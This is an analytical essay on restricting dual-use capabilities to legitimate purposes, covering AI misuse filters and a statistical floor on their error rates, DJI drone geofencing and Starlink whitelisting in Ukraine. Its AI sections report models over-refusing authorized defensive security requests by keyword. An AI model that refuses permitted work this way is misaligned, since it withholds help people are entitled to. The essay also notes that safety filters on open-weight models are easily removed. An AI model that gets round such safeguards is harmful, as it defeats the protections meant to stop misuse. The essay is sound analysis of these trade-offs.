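# Restricting a General Capability to Its Intended Purpose

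## What it means to restrict a general capability to one purpose

A security engineer and a thief may both ask an AI model to search the same company's code for flaws, the engineer to repair them and the thief to break in through them. Their requests are the same, and the same answer would be useful to both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a scheme for offering vetted users more capable models, gives a similar example, in which the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be the start of a responsible repair or of an attack.

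A general capability, such as searching code for flaws, serves many ends, only some of which its provider wants. It is called dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful applications. A purpose restriction is a technical measure meant to keep such a capability usable for the intended ends and unusable for the others. Companies and governments have tried purpose restrictions on many technologies besides AI. Drone makers have programmed aircraft not to fly in certain places, satellite operators have limited which terminals can connect, and governments have allowed chip exports only below a certain performance level. AI companies screen users' requests or try to train models that lack dangerous knowledge.

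AI systems pose the problem to different degrees. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems trained for one task, such as scoring loan applications, with models trained by self-supervision. A self-supervised language model learns by filling in missing words in enormous amounts of text. Nobody trains it at that stage to draft contracts or debug programs, but what it learns lets it do both. The European Union's AI Act accordingly defines a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker brings it to market.

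That definition came late. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, relied heavily on a system's intended purpose, a concept from product safety law, to decide whether it was high-risk. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that GPT-3, one of the best language models of its day, had come out ten months earlier and had no intended purpose. European lawmakers added provisions for general-purpose systems only after ChatGPT's public release in November 2022.

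### Purpose and its proxies

Purpose is a fact about the user. It includes both what the user is trying to bring about and whether the user has the authority to do it. A tester hired by a company to break into its network and a stranger who breaks in out of curiosity may run the same commands and do equally little damage, but the stranger may face up to ten years in a US prison for unauthorized access. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) cites this penalty in its study of when to restrict AI capabilities.

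A drone's software or a content filter cannot measure aims or authority, so it can only check measurable proxies for purpose, such as the drone's location, the account that sent a request, or the request's topic. Because these proxies never match purpose perfectly, a restriction blocks some legitimate uses (false positives) and lets through some illegitimate ones (false negatives).

AI systems often judge a request's purpose by its wording, which is a poor proxy. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer networks. The tasks were defensive and authorized, but the models refused requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the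 models respond to a request's resemblance to harmful content and do not reason about intent or authorization. They also point out that a person can rephrase and try again, whereas an autonomous defensive program cannot.

It isn't obvious what should replace the keywords. Campbell and colleagues want safeguards that analyze intent. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that refusing by topic is too crude, but proposes grading the request itself on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defense, and letting each provider choose how much risk to accept. This largely gives up on inferring purpose, and there is some reason to do so, at least with current methods. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark, keeps the underlying task the same and varies only whether the prompt conveys benign, ambiguous or malicious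 intent. Models with good average safety scores often treated the matched versions inconsistently, and small wording changes in the ambiguous version often changed their responses, which suggests that the responses depend at least partly on phrasing rather than purpose.

### The limit on any test

Better engineering can reduce these errors, but only down to a floor, and a standard result in statistics gives the floor exactly. Consider everything that a test can observe about a use: the text of a request, say, or a drone's coordinates. Let $L$ be the probability distribution of those observations when the use is legitimate, and $M$ the distribution when it is not. The total variation distance between them is

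$$TV(L,M)=\sup_A |M(A)-L(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all the sets of observations that one could single out. In words, it is the largest gap between how often illegitimate uses show some feature and how often legitimate uses show it. A distance of 0 means that the two populations look exactly alike, and a distance of 1 means that they never overlap.

Now take any test. It blocks some set $A$ of observations and lets the rest through, so its false-positive rate is $L(A)$ and its false-negative rate is $1-M(A)$. Adding the two gives

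$$L(A)+1-M(A)=1-[M(A)-L(A)]\ \geq\ 1-TV(L,M).$$

Nothing in this depends on how the test works. A keyword list and the most capable AI classifier face the same floor if they have the same observations to go on. (A test that flips coins does no better, since it only averages over tests that don't.)

Suppose that 70% of attackers' requests and 40% of defenders' requests contain words like "exploit", and that a filter has nothing else to go on. The distance is 0.3, so the two error rates must sum to at least 0.7. Blocking every request with such a word reaches that minimum, because it blocks 40% of defenders' requests and misses 30% of attackers' requests. At the same distance, a provider that wants to miss at most 10% of attackers' requests has to block at least 60% of defenders' requests, and one that wants to block at most 1% of defenders' requests has to miss at least 69% of attackers' requests.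 *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask language models about security, describes this as a two-sided detection problem, in which optimizing one side degrades the other. That trade-off is forced only when the error rates are at their minimum sum. Until then, a bad filter can improve on both sides at once.

At the extreme, the distance is zero. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this the asymmetry problem. Someone responding to a break-in and the person who carried it out can submit the same piece of attack code for analysis, and nothing in the code shows which of them sent it. For that code, the error rates sum to at least 1, and a provider could do as well by blocking at random. The paper adds that responders and attackers do not in practice make the same requests overall, so the distance between the two populations can be well above zero even when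 some individual requests cannot be classified better than chance.

Observing more can lower the floor. Suppose that 80% of legitimate requests come from accounts whose owners have proved that they work in security, but only 20% of illegitimate ones do. The distance is then at least 0.6 and the floor at most 0.4. Extra information can never reduce the distance, because a test can ignore it. According to a lemma in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), the combined distance for two independent observations is at least as large as either distance alone and no larger than their sum. The lemma also applies to judging a user's behavior over many outputs instead of one, an approach Anderljung and Hazell favor. Over $N$ independent requests from the same user, the distance can grow at most $N$-fold, so ten requests with a distance of 0.02 each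 have a combined distance of at most 0.2.

OpenAI's scheme applies this reasoning by using identity as added context. In the example above, though, a filter that relies only on the account blocks the 20% of legitimate requests that come from people without the credentials. The distance can also change, because attackers have some control over how they appear. Anyone can declare good intentions, for example, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites a study of web-security challenges in which stated benign intent was not a reliable basis for deciding what to refuse. Anderljung and Hazell argue for the same reason that restrictions often work best when their details stay private, as speed cameras do when drivers don't know where they are. So a distance measured before a restriction takes effect is probably an optimistic estimate of the distance afterwards.

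### Rare misuse and the cost of blocking

Each error rate is a share of one population, and the populations may differ enormously in size. If 1,000 of one million requests are harmful, a detector that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate ones will block 990 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. About 91% of the requests it blocks are legitimate, even though it is a very good detector, with error rates that sum to 0.02, which is possible only if the distance is at least 0.98.

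| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

This follows from Bayes' theorem and applies to any search for rare things. Cowan (2026), in a physics lecture, uses the same starting probability of 0.001 to calculate the share of events passing a test that are the ones a physicist wants. Catching the last ten harmful requests would barely change the legitimate share of blocked requests, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lower it to about half.

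Whether 91% is too high depends on what is at stake in each request. Anderljung and Hazell call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They suggest that decision-makers estimate it as the product of two ratios:

$$\text{Value Ratio}=\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}}\times\frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

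$$\text{Targetedness Ratio}=\frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}\times\frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}$$

Here the true-positive rate is the share of misuses that the restriction catches, and the "effect" is how much of the harm or value disappears when the restriction applies. At one point their prose inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but the formula fits their argument. The product is the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value that it destroys, so a result above 1 favors restricting, leaving aside the cost of building and running the restriction.

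The detector above has a true-positive rate 99 times its false-positive rate, but there are 999 legitimate requests for every harmful one. If blocking removes all the harm of a misuse and all the value of a use, the restriction breaks even when the average misuse does about ten times as much harm as the average use does good. Real detectors can be much worse. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier for recognizing AI-written text that had a true-positive rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9%, a ratio of about 3. At those rates, with the same mix of requests, the average misuse would have to do roughly 350 times as much harm as the average use does good for the restriction to break even.

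Some misuses probably meet even that standard. In 2021 two researchers used a drug-discovery model to design poisons, and in a few hours on a 2015 laptop it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such models only through a service that filters out highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for people who need them, such as researchers working on antidotes. They think society should usually act later, by limiting the harm or punishing whoever caused it, because more is known by then. They think restricting the capability itself makes sense when later measures would not be enough, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction hardly affects legitimate use.

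### Control and possession

How much the enforcer of a restriction can observe, and how long the restriction lasts, depend on who holds the thing it restricts. For AI, that thing is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests without receiving the weights. The provider can inspect each request, refuse it, compare it with the account's earlier ones, close the account, and fix the filter soon after someone gets past it. It can also set different limits for different customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted for selected users.

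An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Users can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less work than training a model from scratch, and Wang and colleagues note that people can do it without knowing how the original was built and without its makers knowing. Any restriction has to be in the weights or in software supplied with them, and users can modify either in private for as long as they like. According to Anderljung and Hazell, users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could switch off its safety filter with trivial effort.

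Physical products divide in a similar way. A commercial drone's preset boundaries are built into a machine the customer owns, whereas a satellite terminal is of little use unless the operator keeps providing the service. Many products combine the two, with the user holding a device that needs the maker's servers for updates or permission.

Defenders can also have legitimate reasons to possess a model. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes how running an open-weight model locally lets a defender keep working on sensitive material from an attack. Running it locally also removes the provider's filter and central updates, and the paper treats the choice as a trade-off that leaves the dual-use problem unsolved. The student defenders in Campbell's data could use a local model to avoid unwarranted refusals, but so could the people the refusals were meant to stop.

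### Generality as an excuse

Purpose is hard to check, so perhaps providers should not have to check it. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, just as the developer of a web browser or a calculator cannot. He adds that liability for general-purpose tools would leave only big companies with large legal teams able to make them. He would regulate high-risk applications instead. Wang and colleagues also prefer to regulate uses, because the features that all uses of a general model share, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm.

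Grimmelmann and Widder's *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, a poster paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, examines the excuse that a technology with harmful uses also has other uses. They find the excuse intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why the other uses should override the harmful ones. They argue that it is persuasive only in some circumstances. They identify six factors that explain when a provider can disavow the responsibility it would ordinarily bear, and use them to analyze generative AI.

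The Misuse-Use Tradeoff suggests one way to make sense of the puzzle. The maker of a calculator can observe almost nothing that separates a fraudster's sums from an accountant's, so any restriction would block about the same share of both. The only question left is whether the misuses outweigh the uses overall, and for calculators they plainly do not. Anderljung and Hazell think they do for DeepNude, an application that removed the clothing from pictures of people, and that it would be better if the capability did not exist. Between these cases are products for which a reasonably well-targeted restriction is available. Their good uses are a weak reason for leaving the restriction out, because most of those uses would survive it.

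American copyright law has a version of the excuse that depends on control. Under the staple-article rule, from the Supreme Court's *Sony* decision on home video recorders, selling a product with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller liable for customers' infringements. Anderson, writing in a New York University law journal in 2025, argues that the rule may shield AI model developers, but only if they have no ongoing relationship with their users and do nothing else that indicates an intent to induce infringement. He notes that such a relationship may be desirable because it lets a developer deliver beneficial updates. A developer that publishes its weights and has no further contact with users could therefore be safer from copyright claims than one that keeps the model on its own computers, where it can still screen requests and fix its filters.

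## Geofencing in consumer drones

Geofencing means changing how a device works, or disabling it, based on its location. A drone has to track its position to hover in one spot and fly itself home, so its maker can geofence it without adding a sensor. The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, began geofencing its products in 2013 to keep them away from airports, and later added prisons, power plants and other sensitive places. In January 2024 it started to replace these restrictions with warnings.

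### How the geofence worked

DJI's drones found their position by GPS and compared it with a map of zones. If a drone was in or near a restricted area, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not enter (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*). Some other drones may stop their rotors or make an emergency landing, according to *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021).

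Not every zone blocked flight. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, list the four kinds that DJI used at the time:

| Zone | What the software did | How the pilot could proceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Showed a message | Keep flying |
| Enhanced Warning | Showed a message and restricted flight | Override the restriction in the app |
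| Authorization | Showed a message and restricted flight | Override it with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | Showed a message and prevented flight | Apply to DJI |

In 2015, DJI users could verify an account with a phone number and a credit card. DJI then knew who was unlocking a zone but not what they meant to do there. DJI's staff read every application for the strictest zones.

Airports had a more elaborate shape. Inside a circle around the airport, a drone could not take off or fly at all. Outside the circle there was a ceiling, which began at 20 meters and rose outward at 15 degrees, so that at a distance of $d$ meters from the circle it stood at

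$$h = 20 + d\tan 15^\circ$$

meters. Half a kilometer out, a drone could climb to about 154 meters. The slope continued to a maximum of 500 meters, DJI's general altitude limit.

DJI later redrew these zones. In October 2018 it announced a refinement for airports. An American association of airport executives welcomed the change, partly because it gave pilots more areas to fly in, according to a statement printed by Sensors and Systems. In February 2019, after drone sightings had disrupted London's Gatwick airport, DJI announced larger zones for Europe shaped like a three-dimensional bow tie, The Verge reported in *DJI will toughen up airport geofencing after recent drone disruption*. Planes fly low off the ends of a runway but rarely at its sides, so a zone that follows the runway can cover more of the airspace where drones are dangerous while blocking less of the rest.

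### From no-fly zones to warnings

In January 2015 a government employee crashed a DJI drone on the White House grounds. Within days DJI released an update that restricted flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015) noted that most owners could decline the update and lose only future features. That November DJI announced live data on temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and let verified users unlock some zones themselves. It added more zones in 2016.

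In *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2015) compared geofencing to digital rights management, the software that limits what buyers can do with films and music, and predicted that geofencing would fail in the same ways. The comparison fits in that the customer holds the machine and DJI, unlike the satellite operator Starlink, had no service to cut off.

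DJI itself decided to end the no-fly zones. Every former Restricted Zone becomes an Enhanced Warning Zone, where the app displays an alert that the pilot can dismiss. The change began in the UK, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, and in the United States on January 13, 2025. DJI (2025) said that the remaining EU countries would get the update the same month. On November 17, 2025, the company began extending the change to all remaining markets, with agricultural drones to follow from December and the unlocking service to close in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

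DJI gives several reasons. The system was voluntary and dated from a time when governments had few rules for drones. Since then regulators have published official maps, which DJI's map did not always match. Regulators also hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none required geofencing. In a follow-up post, DJI added that the system had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That description fits the warnings, but hardly the Restricted Zones, which nobody could enter without DJI's permission.

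The argument from regulators' silence is also weaker than it looks. In *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, an interview for The Verge, Hollister asked whether regulators had left geofencing out of their rules because most drones already had it. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, replied that one company's practice was no reason to leave the others unregulated. But some evidence supports Hollister's suggestion. In 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America. When it stalled, Leswing wrote that this might not matter, because the industry seemed to want to solve the problem itself.

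DJI's best argument is that geofencing blocked legitimate flights. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in airspace where a pilot needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An automated system called LAANC can grant that permission almost instantly, but a roof surveyor might miss the approved time slot while waiting for DJI to approve the flight too. Welsh said DJI tried to process applications within an hour, but DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) describes waits of hours or days. Police and fire crews had the same problem when they went to help a neighboring agency. DJI could not identify a death that a delay had caused, though Wayne Baker, its public safety integration director, thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

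This is a good reason to unlock the airspace over ordinary roofs, but a poor one to unlock it over the White House or a nuclear power plant, where few people can lawfully fly a drone. Hollister asked why DJI had not kept its zones in such places. Welsh answered that the company had considered it but decided it would still take responsibility away from the operator, and he compared a drone to a Cessna, which doesn't stop its pilot from flying anywhere. But a Cessna pilot has a license and many hours of training, and Welsh himself said geofencing was originally needed because anyone could buy a drone in a shop and be flying it half an hour later.

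Brendan Schulman, who once had Welsh's job, also predicted that DJI's decision could have an enormous impact, especially among people who know little about airspace restrictions. In posts quoted in The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*, he wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, but the quoted posts don't identify that evidence. When The Verge asked DJI whether it had studied the risks beforehand, the company cited no study and said that the European change had produced no evidence of increased risk. The European results may understate the risk, since the hard zones around UK airports reportedly stayed in place at that stage.

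### Measured effects

The most direct public measurement comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace and colleagues ran a rooftop receiver for 19 days in February and March 2018 to pick up the radio link between DJI drones and their controllers. After cleaning the data, they had 258 detections of 77 drones. None were in Restricted Zones, two were in Authorization Zones, 129 (half) were in Enhanced Warning Zones, and 227 were in at least one Warning Zone. They concluded that geofencing works only if it imposes some restriction on the flight. An earlier study from the same university reached the same conclusion, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*.

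These numbers fit the view that hard zones work and warnings don't, but they don't prove it. Zero detections out of 258 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2% (the 95% bound for zero events in $n$ independent trials is about $3/n$), or about 4% if each drone counts only once. More importantly, nobody knows how many of these pilots would have entered the Restricted Zones if they could. The zones covered only part of the area, and there was no comparison period without them.

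The evidence about warnings has a different gap, because Wallace and colleagues didn't measure what share of warned pilots ignored the warning. They say that at least half of the operators acknowledged a warning and flew on, but that figure is the share of detections inside the zones. Anyone who looked at the map and went elsewhere would be missing from the count. Also, 50 of the 258 detections had a maximum altitude of zero, so some of those drones may never have left the ground. I still expect warnings to stop fewer flights than locks do, and DJI has now moved its former no-fly zones into the category that held half the detections in Tampa.

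A larger study ended just before the American change. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), which the FAA sponsored and Wallace led, tracked drones near several airports in Indiana and Florida, mostly between November 2023 and November 2024. In the controlled airspace around three of those airports, 478 of 1,120 flights (43%) exceeded the FAA's standard maximum altitude for their location. Some of the pilots may have had special permission, but DJI's geofence evidently enforced the FAA's limits poorly, as one would expect if the two maps differed.

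The ASSURE team wrote in March 2025 that the effect of removing the geofence was unknown, but predicted more incursions into airports, prisons and other protected places. The team based its prediction on the number of DJI drones in use and on flights it had already seen over restricted sites, including one over a federal prison and a county jail in Terre Haute. Those flights took place while the geofence was still active, so they show that people want to fly there and that the geofence did not keep every drone out.

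### The collision over Los Angeles

On January 9, 2025, four days before DJI changed its geofencing in the United States, Peter Akemann launched a small DJI drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), he flew it at least 2,500 meters, lost sight of it, and hit a firefighting plane with two crew members on board, making a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing. Repairs cost at least $65,169, and the plane was out of service for about five days, according to Winton and Fry of the Los Angeles Times. The FAA had banned drones from the area. In September a judge sentenced Akemann to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000, as KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super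 Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025) reported.

The collision happened before DJI removed its no-fly zones, so the removal can't have caused it. Welsh told Hollister that DJI had put a self-unlocking zone over the fires, which pilots could open for themselves, rather than a no-fly zone, because firefighters often need to fly drones there too. He added that a temporary zone reaches only drones whose operators have gone online to receive it, so a hard lock might have stopped the firefighters and missed the sightseers. Neither his account nor the Justice Department's establishes whether Akemann's drone had received the zone or, if it had, whether he dismissed a warning.

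The collision is better evidence about who causes the harm. Akemann wanted to see the fire damage and had no apparent wish to hurt anyone. An earlier collision between a drone and a Black Hawk helicopter near New York had a similar cause. According to Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision*, the drone's operator was 2.5 miles away and did not know he was violating a temporary restriction. A lock would plausibly have stopped either flight if the drone had received the current map.

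### Identifying drones instead of stopping them

American regulators have emphasized Remote ID, which works like a license plate, more than geofencing. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) established the requirement, which took full effect in early 2024. A drone continuously broadcasts its identification number, position, altitude, speed and its operator's location. Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* gives the range as two to three miles. The broadcast contains no personal information, but authorities can use the number to look for the owner.

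The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *Summary of FAA's Final Rule on Remote ID* explains that a drone with built-in Remote ID equipment must be unable to take off unless it is broadcasting. Legitimate users can comply with this condition much more easily than with a no-fly zone, because a surveyor and a fire crew can both broadcast and start work immediately.

However, Remote ID acts mainly after the fact. Someone with a receiver has to be within radio range, and ASSURE found that most flights were too short to leave much chance to intervene. Recreational drones under 250 grams are also exempt unless the pilot has listed them in an FAA registration. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) pointed out that DJI's geofence had covered these models too, so its removal left some of them with neither geofencing nor Remote ID.

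Akemann's drone was in this weight class. DJI told Hollister that it didn't know whether the drone had been broadcasting, and that it had given the FBI the buyer's email address and shipping information. The FBI found Akemann, but the sales records that helped would be less useful for finding someone who had bought a drone secondhand.

The European Union also relies on informing the pilot. Its Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of drone to have a "geo-awareness" function, which loads official data on restricted zones and alerts the pilot to a possible breach. It does not require the drone to block the flight. Heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* describes DJI's European update, which is consistent with this because the apps show the authorities' own maps and only issue warnings.

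### How good a proxy is place?

A careless pilot's flight is dangerous mostly because it is in the wrong place, so location is an excellent proxy for the danger. Suppose that every careless flight worth stopping enters a protected zone, and that 5% of lawful flights do. For a filter that checks only location, the total variation distance between the two groups is then 0.95, so the rates at which it misses careless flights and blocks lawful ones can sum to as little as 0.05.

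Locks can also block a lot of lawful traffic inside the zones. Around Daytona Beach's airport, ASSURE could match 179 of 335 flights to the time and place of a LAANC approval. If those matches are right, a lock on that whole area would have blocked 179 authorized flights to stop at most 156 unauthorized ones. Around Terre Haute, the figures were 121 authorized and at most 255 unauthorized. A lock that automatically recognized FAA approvals could have let many of the authorized flights proceed, and it seems a pity that DJI went from manual review to no locks without trying one.

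Some hostile pilots want to reach protected places, but unlike careless pilots, they have a reason to look for a way around the restriction. AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch* describes a man jailed for four months after he flew a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. Investigators found that he had searched online for the rules on flying there and had exchanged messages about defeating altitude limits. Geofencing can still stop malicious pilots who are unprepared, so Welsh goes too far in saying that it "was never going to stop a bad actor from doing something wrong". Commercial UAV News' *Dedrone's Mary Lou Smulders Discusses the Impact of DJI's Geofencing Decision* warns that removing geofencing will make restricted airspace easier to enter for both ill-intentioned pilots and amateurs, though Dedrone sells drone detection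 and has an interest in the matter.

Other harmful flights do not need to go near a protected place. In April 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced Christopher Laney to 174 months in prison for using a drone to deliver fentanyl and other drugs to buyers, one of whom died of an overdose (DEA, 2026). If such deliveries go to the same sorts of addresses as lawful ones, 5% of them will also enter a protected zone, and the distance falls from 0.95 to zero. Better maps would not help, because nobody can mark drug buyers' addresses in advance.

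## Authenticating terminals, parts and payloads

Authentication means checking that a user, device or part is the one it claims to be, usually with cryptography. A geofence restricts use by location alone, but a satellite operator that authenticates its terminals can connect one and refuse another a few hundred meters away. The largest public trial of this is in Ukraine, where since February 2026 SpaceX has connected only the Starlink terminals that the Ukrainian government has approved.

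### Challenge and response

A password is a weak way to identify a device, because anyone who overhears it can repeat it. Challenge-response authentication avoids the problem by never sending the secret. Suppose that a terminal and a network share a secret key $k$, a long random number stored in the terminal. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The terminal sends its identifier and asks to connect.
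2. The network picks a fresh random number $r$, the challenge, and sends it.
3. The terminal computes $a=f(k,r)$ and sends back $a$. The function $f$ is public, but nobody can feasibly predict its output without knowing $k$.
4. The network computes $f(k,r)$ for itself and accepts the terminal if the two results match.

An eavesdropper who records the challenge $r$ and the answer $a$ cannot reuse them, because the network will send a different challenge next time. A blind guess at a 128-bit answer succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$. In another version, the terminal signs the challenge with a private key and the network checks the signature with the matching public key, so the network stores nothing that a thief could use to impersonate the terminal.

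A correct answer proves that the sender could use the key at that moment. If the key has never left the terminal, the answer also identifies the terminal. It doesn't identify whoever is holding the terminal, and a stolen terminal still answers correctly. Linking the terminal to a person requires a record, which is only as reliable as the clerk or website that created it. Even a perfect record doesn't show what that person will do with the connection.

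### Starlink before the whitelist

Starlink provides internet access through satellites in low orbit. Its first terminals reached Ukraine on February 28, 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, and by the fall of 2025 the country had about 200,000, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). Only half had come through official channels. Soldiers and volunteers had bought many of the army's terminals with their own money, so there was probably no complete record of who owned which terminal.

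SpaceX's early restrictions on Starlink were geographic. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* explains that the company does not operate in Russia, so Ukrainian long-range drones lost their connection when they crossed the border. Ukrainian units also reportedly lost access during their 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region. Meduza also says that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had coverage disabled in Crimea to prevent an attack on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Musk says that coverage there was already off and that he refused a request to turn it on.

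The company also tried to restrict what people did with the connection. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it was limiting the control of attack drones through Starlink. Military customers can instead use Starshield, a separate service based on Starlink technology that SpaceX sells under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. Kuragina reports that an earlier contract covered 500 terminals in Ukraine and that one disclosed in December 2024 added 2,500 more.

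None of this kept Russian troops off the network. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) notes that Starlink covered all of Ukraine within its internationally recognized borders, including Russian-occupied areas. By 2023 Russian units were getting terminals through third countries in Central Asia and the Persian Gulf and using them to stream drone video to their headquarters. SpaceX could have switched off service in front-line areas, but in February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that this would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drone operations. Location was a very poor proxy for which side was using a terminal, because the two armies were only a few kilometers apart and Ukrainian drones flew over Russian positions.

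In the fall of 2025 Rubicon, a drone unit of the Russian defense ministry, began putting Starlink terminals on cheap strike drones and attacking targets 20 to 80 kilometers behind Ukrainian lines. The satellite link let a distant operator watch live video and steer toward a moving vehicle, which Russia had previously struggled to hit that far behind the lines. *Ukraine Responds to Russia's Starlink Use* (Lapaiev, 2026) describes three attacks in which it considers Starlink's role likely but unproven. One hit helicopters. Another, on January 27, hit a train carrying 291 passengers and killed six people. The third, on February 1, hit a bus taking miners home from their shift and killed 12.

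### The speed limit and the list

SpaceX's first response, at the end of January 2026, was a speed limit. Lapaiev puts the limit at 75 km/h, while Meduza reports that terminals restart above 90 km/h. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* cites a range of 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the Russian drones. None of the three gives an official SpaceX figure, and later reports also conflict. In October, a charity's drone specialist told Militarnyi (*Restrictions on Starlink*, 2026) that ordinary terminals dropped out at average speeds above 70 km/h, while a military source quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) said that standard terminals on drones worked at up to 160 km/h. The threshold may have varied over time or between terminals.

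A limit of either 75 or 90 km/h also blocks terminals in cars on a highway or on moving trains. Speed distinguishes strike drones from houses and command posts quite well, but a stationary Russian headquarters can still use its terminal.

The whitelist, which blocks every terminal not on an approved list, dealt with the headquarters. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) reported on February 2 that the government had adopted a resolution creating it. Russian military bloggers wrote on February 4 that front-line troops had lost access, and by February 5 officials and commentators on both sides were describing the consequences. Khimich explains in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026) that Ukraine compiles the list and SpaceX permits or blocks each terminal.

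Owners had to submit their terminals' identifying numbers, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *White list for Starlink terminals*. Civilians could register at post offices and government service centers, businesses online, and soldiers through DELTA, the armed forces' secure system. Meduza says that people with several terminals had to bring them to a service center, so that collaborators could not register them remotely for the Russian army.

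Identifying numbers are easy to copy, so a whitelist of them can only keep out unlisted terminals if one terminal can't impersonate another. Challenge-response authentication is the standard way to prevent impersonation, but public accounts of the whitelist don't describe the cryptography behind it.

The whitelist did not replace the speed limit. The ministry said that even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. Ukraine's own strike drones needed to fly faster, so they used Starshield accounts, for which SpaceX had lifted the limit. Between February and October 2026 the combined rules were roughly these:

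| Terminal in Ukraine | Stationary or slow | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not on the whitelist | Blocked | Blocked |
| On the whitelist, ordinary account | Works | Loses connection |
| On the whitelist, military Starshield account | Works | Works |

Authentication made the speed limit much less disruptive for Ukraine, because the account distinguished Ukrainian strike drones from Russian ones, which speed alone could not do.

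### Effects on both armies

Ukrainian officials described the result as a Russian collapse. Fedorov, by then defense minister, said Russian terminals had been blocked. The government's Stratcom Centre said assaults had stopped and Russian command was close to a critical state. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defense ministry, called it a "disaster" for Russia. Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian partisan group, claimed that a breakdown in communications had led Russian troops to kill 12 of their own men, but TWZ could not verify the claim.

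Officials at war have strong reasons to exaggerate such things. The Russian statements that TWZ collected are better evidence, because they were embarrassing to make. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and state broadcasting executive, wrote of a "hellish mess". The military blogger Alexander Sladkov conceded "significant difficulties", and the channel Colonelcassad said that no alternative of the same quality existed. Some of these writers wanted Russia to build its own network and may have overstated the damage to support that case. Still, both sides agreed that the cutoff was real and did damage, though neither provided a measurement of how much or for how long.

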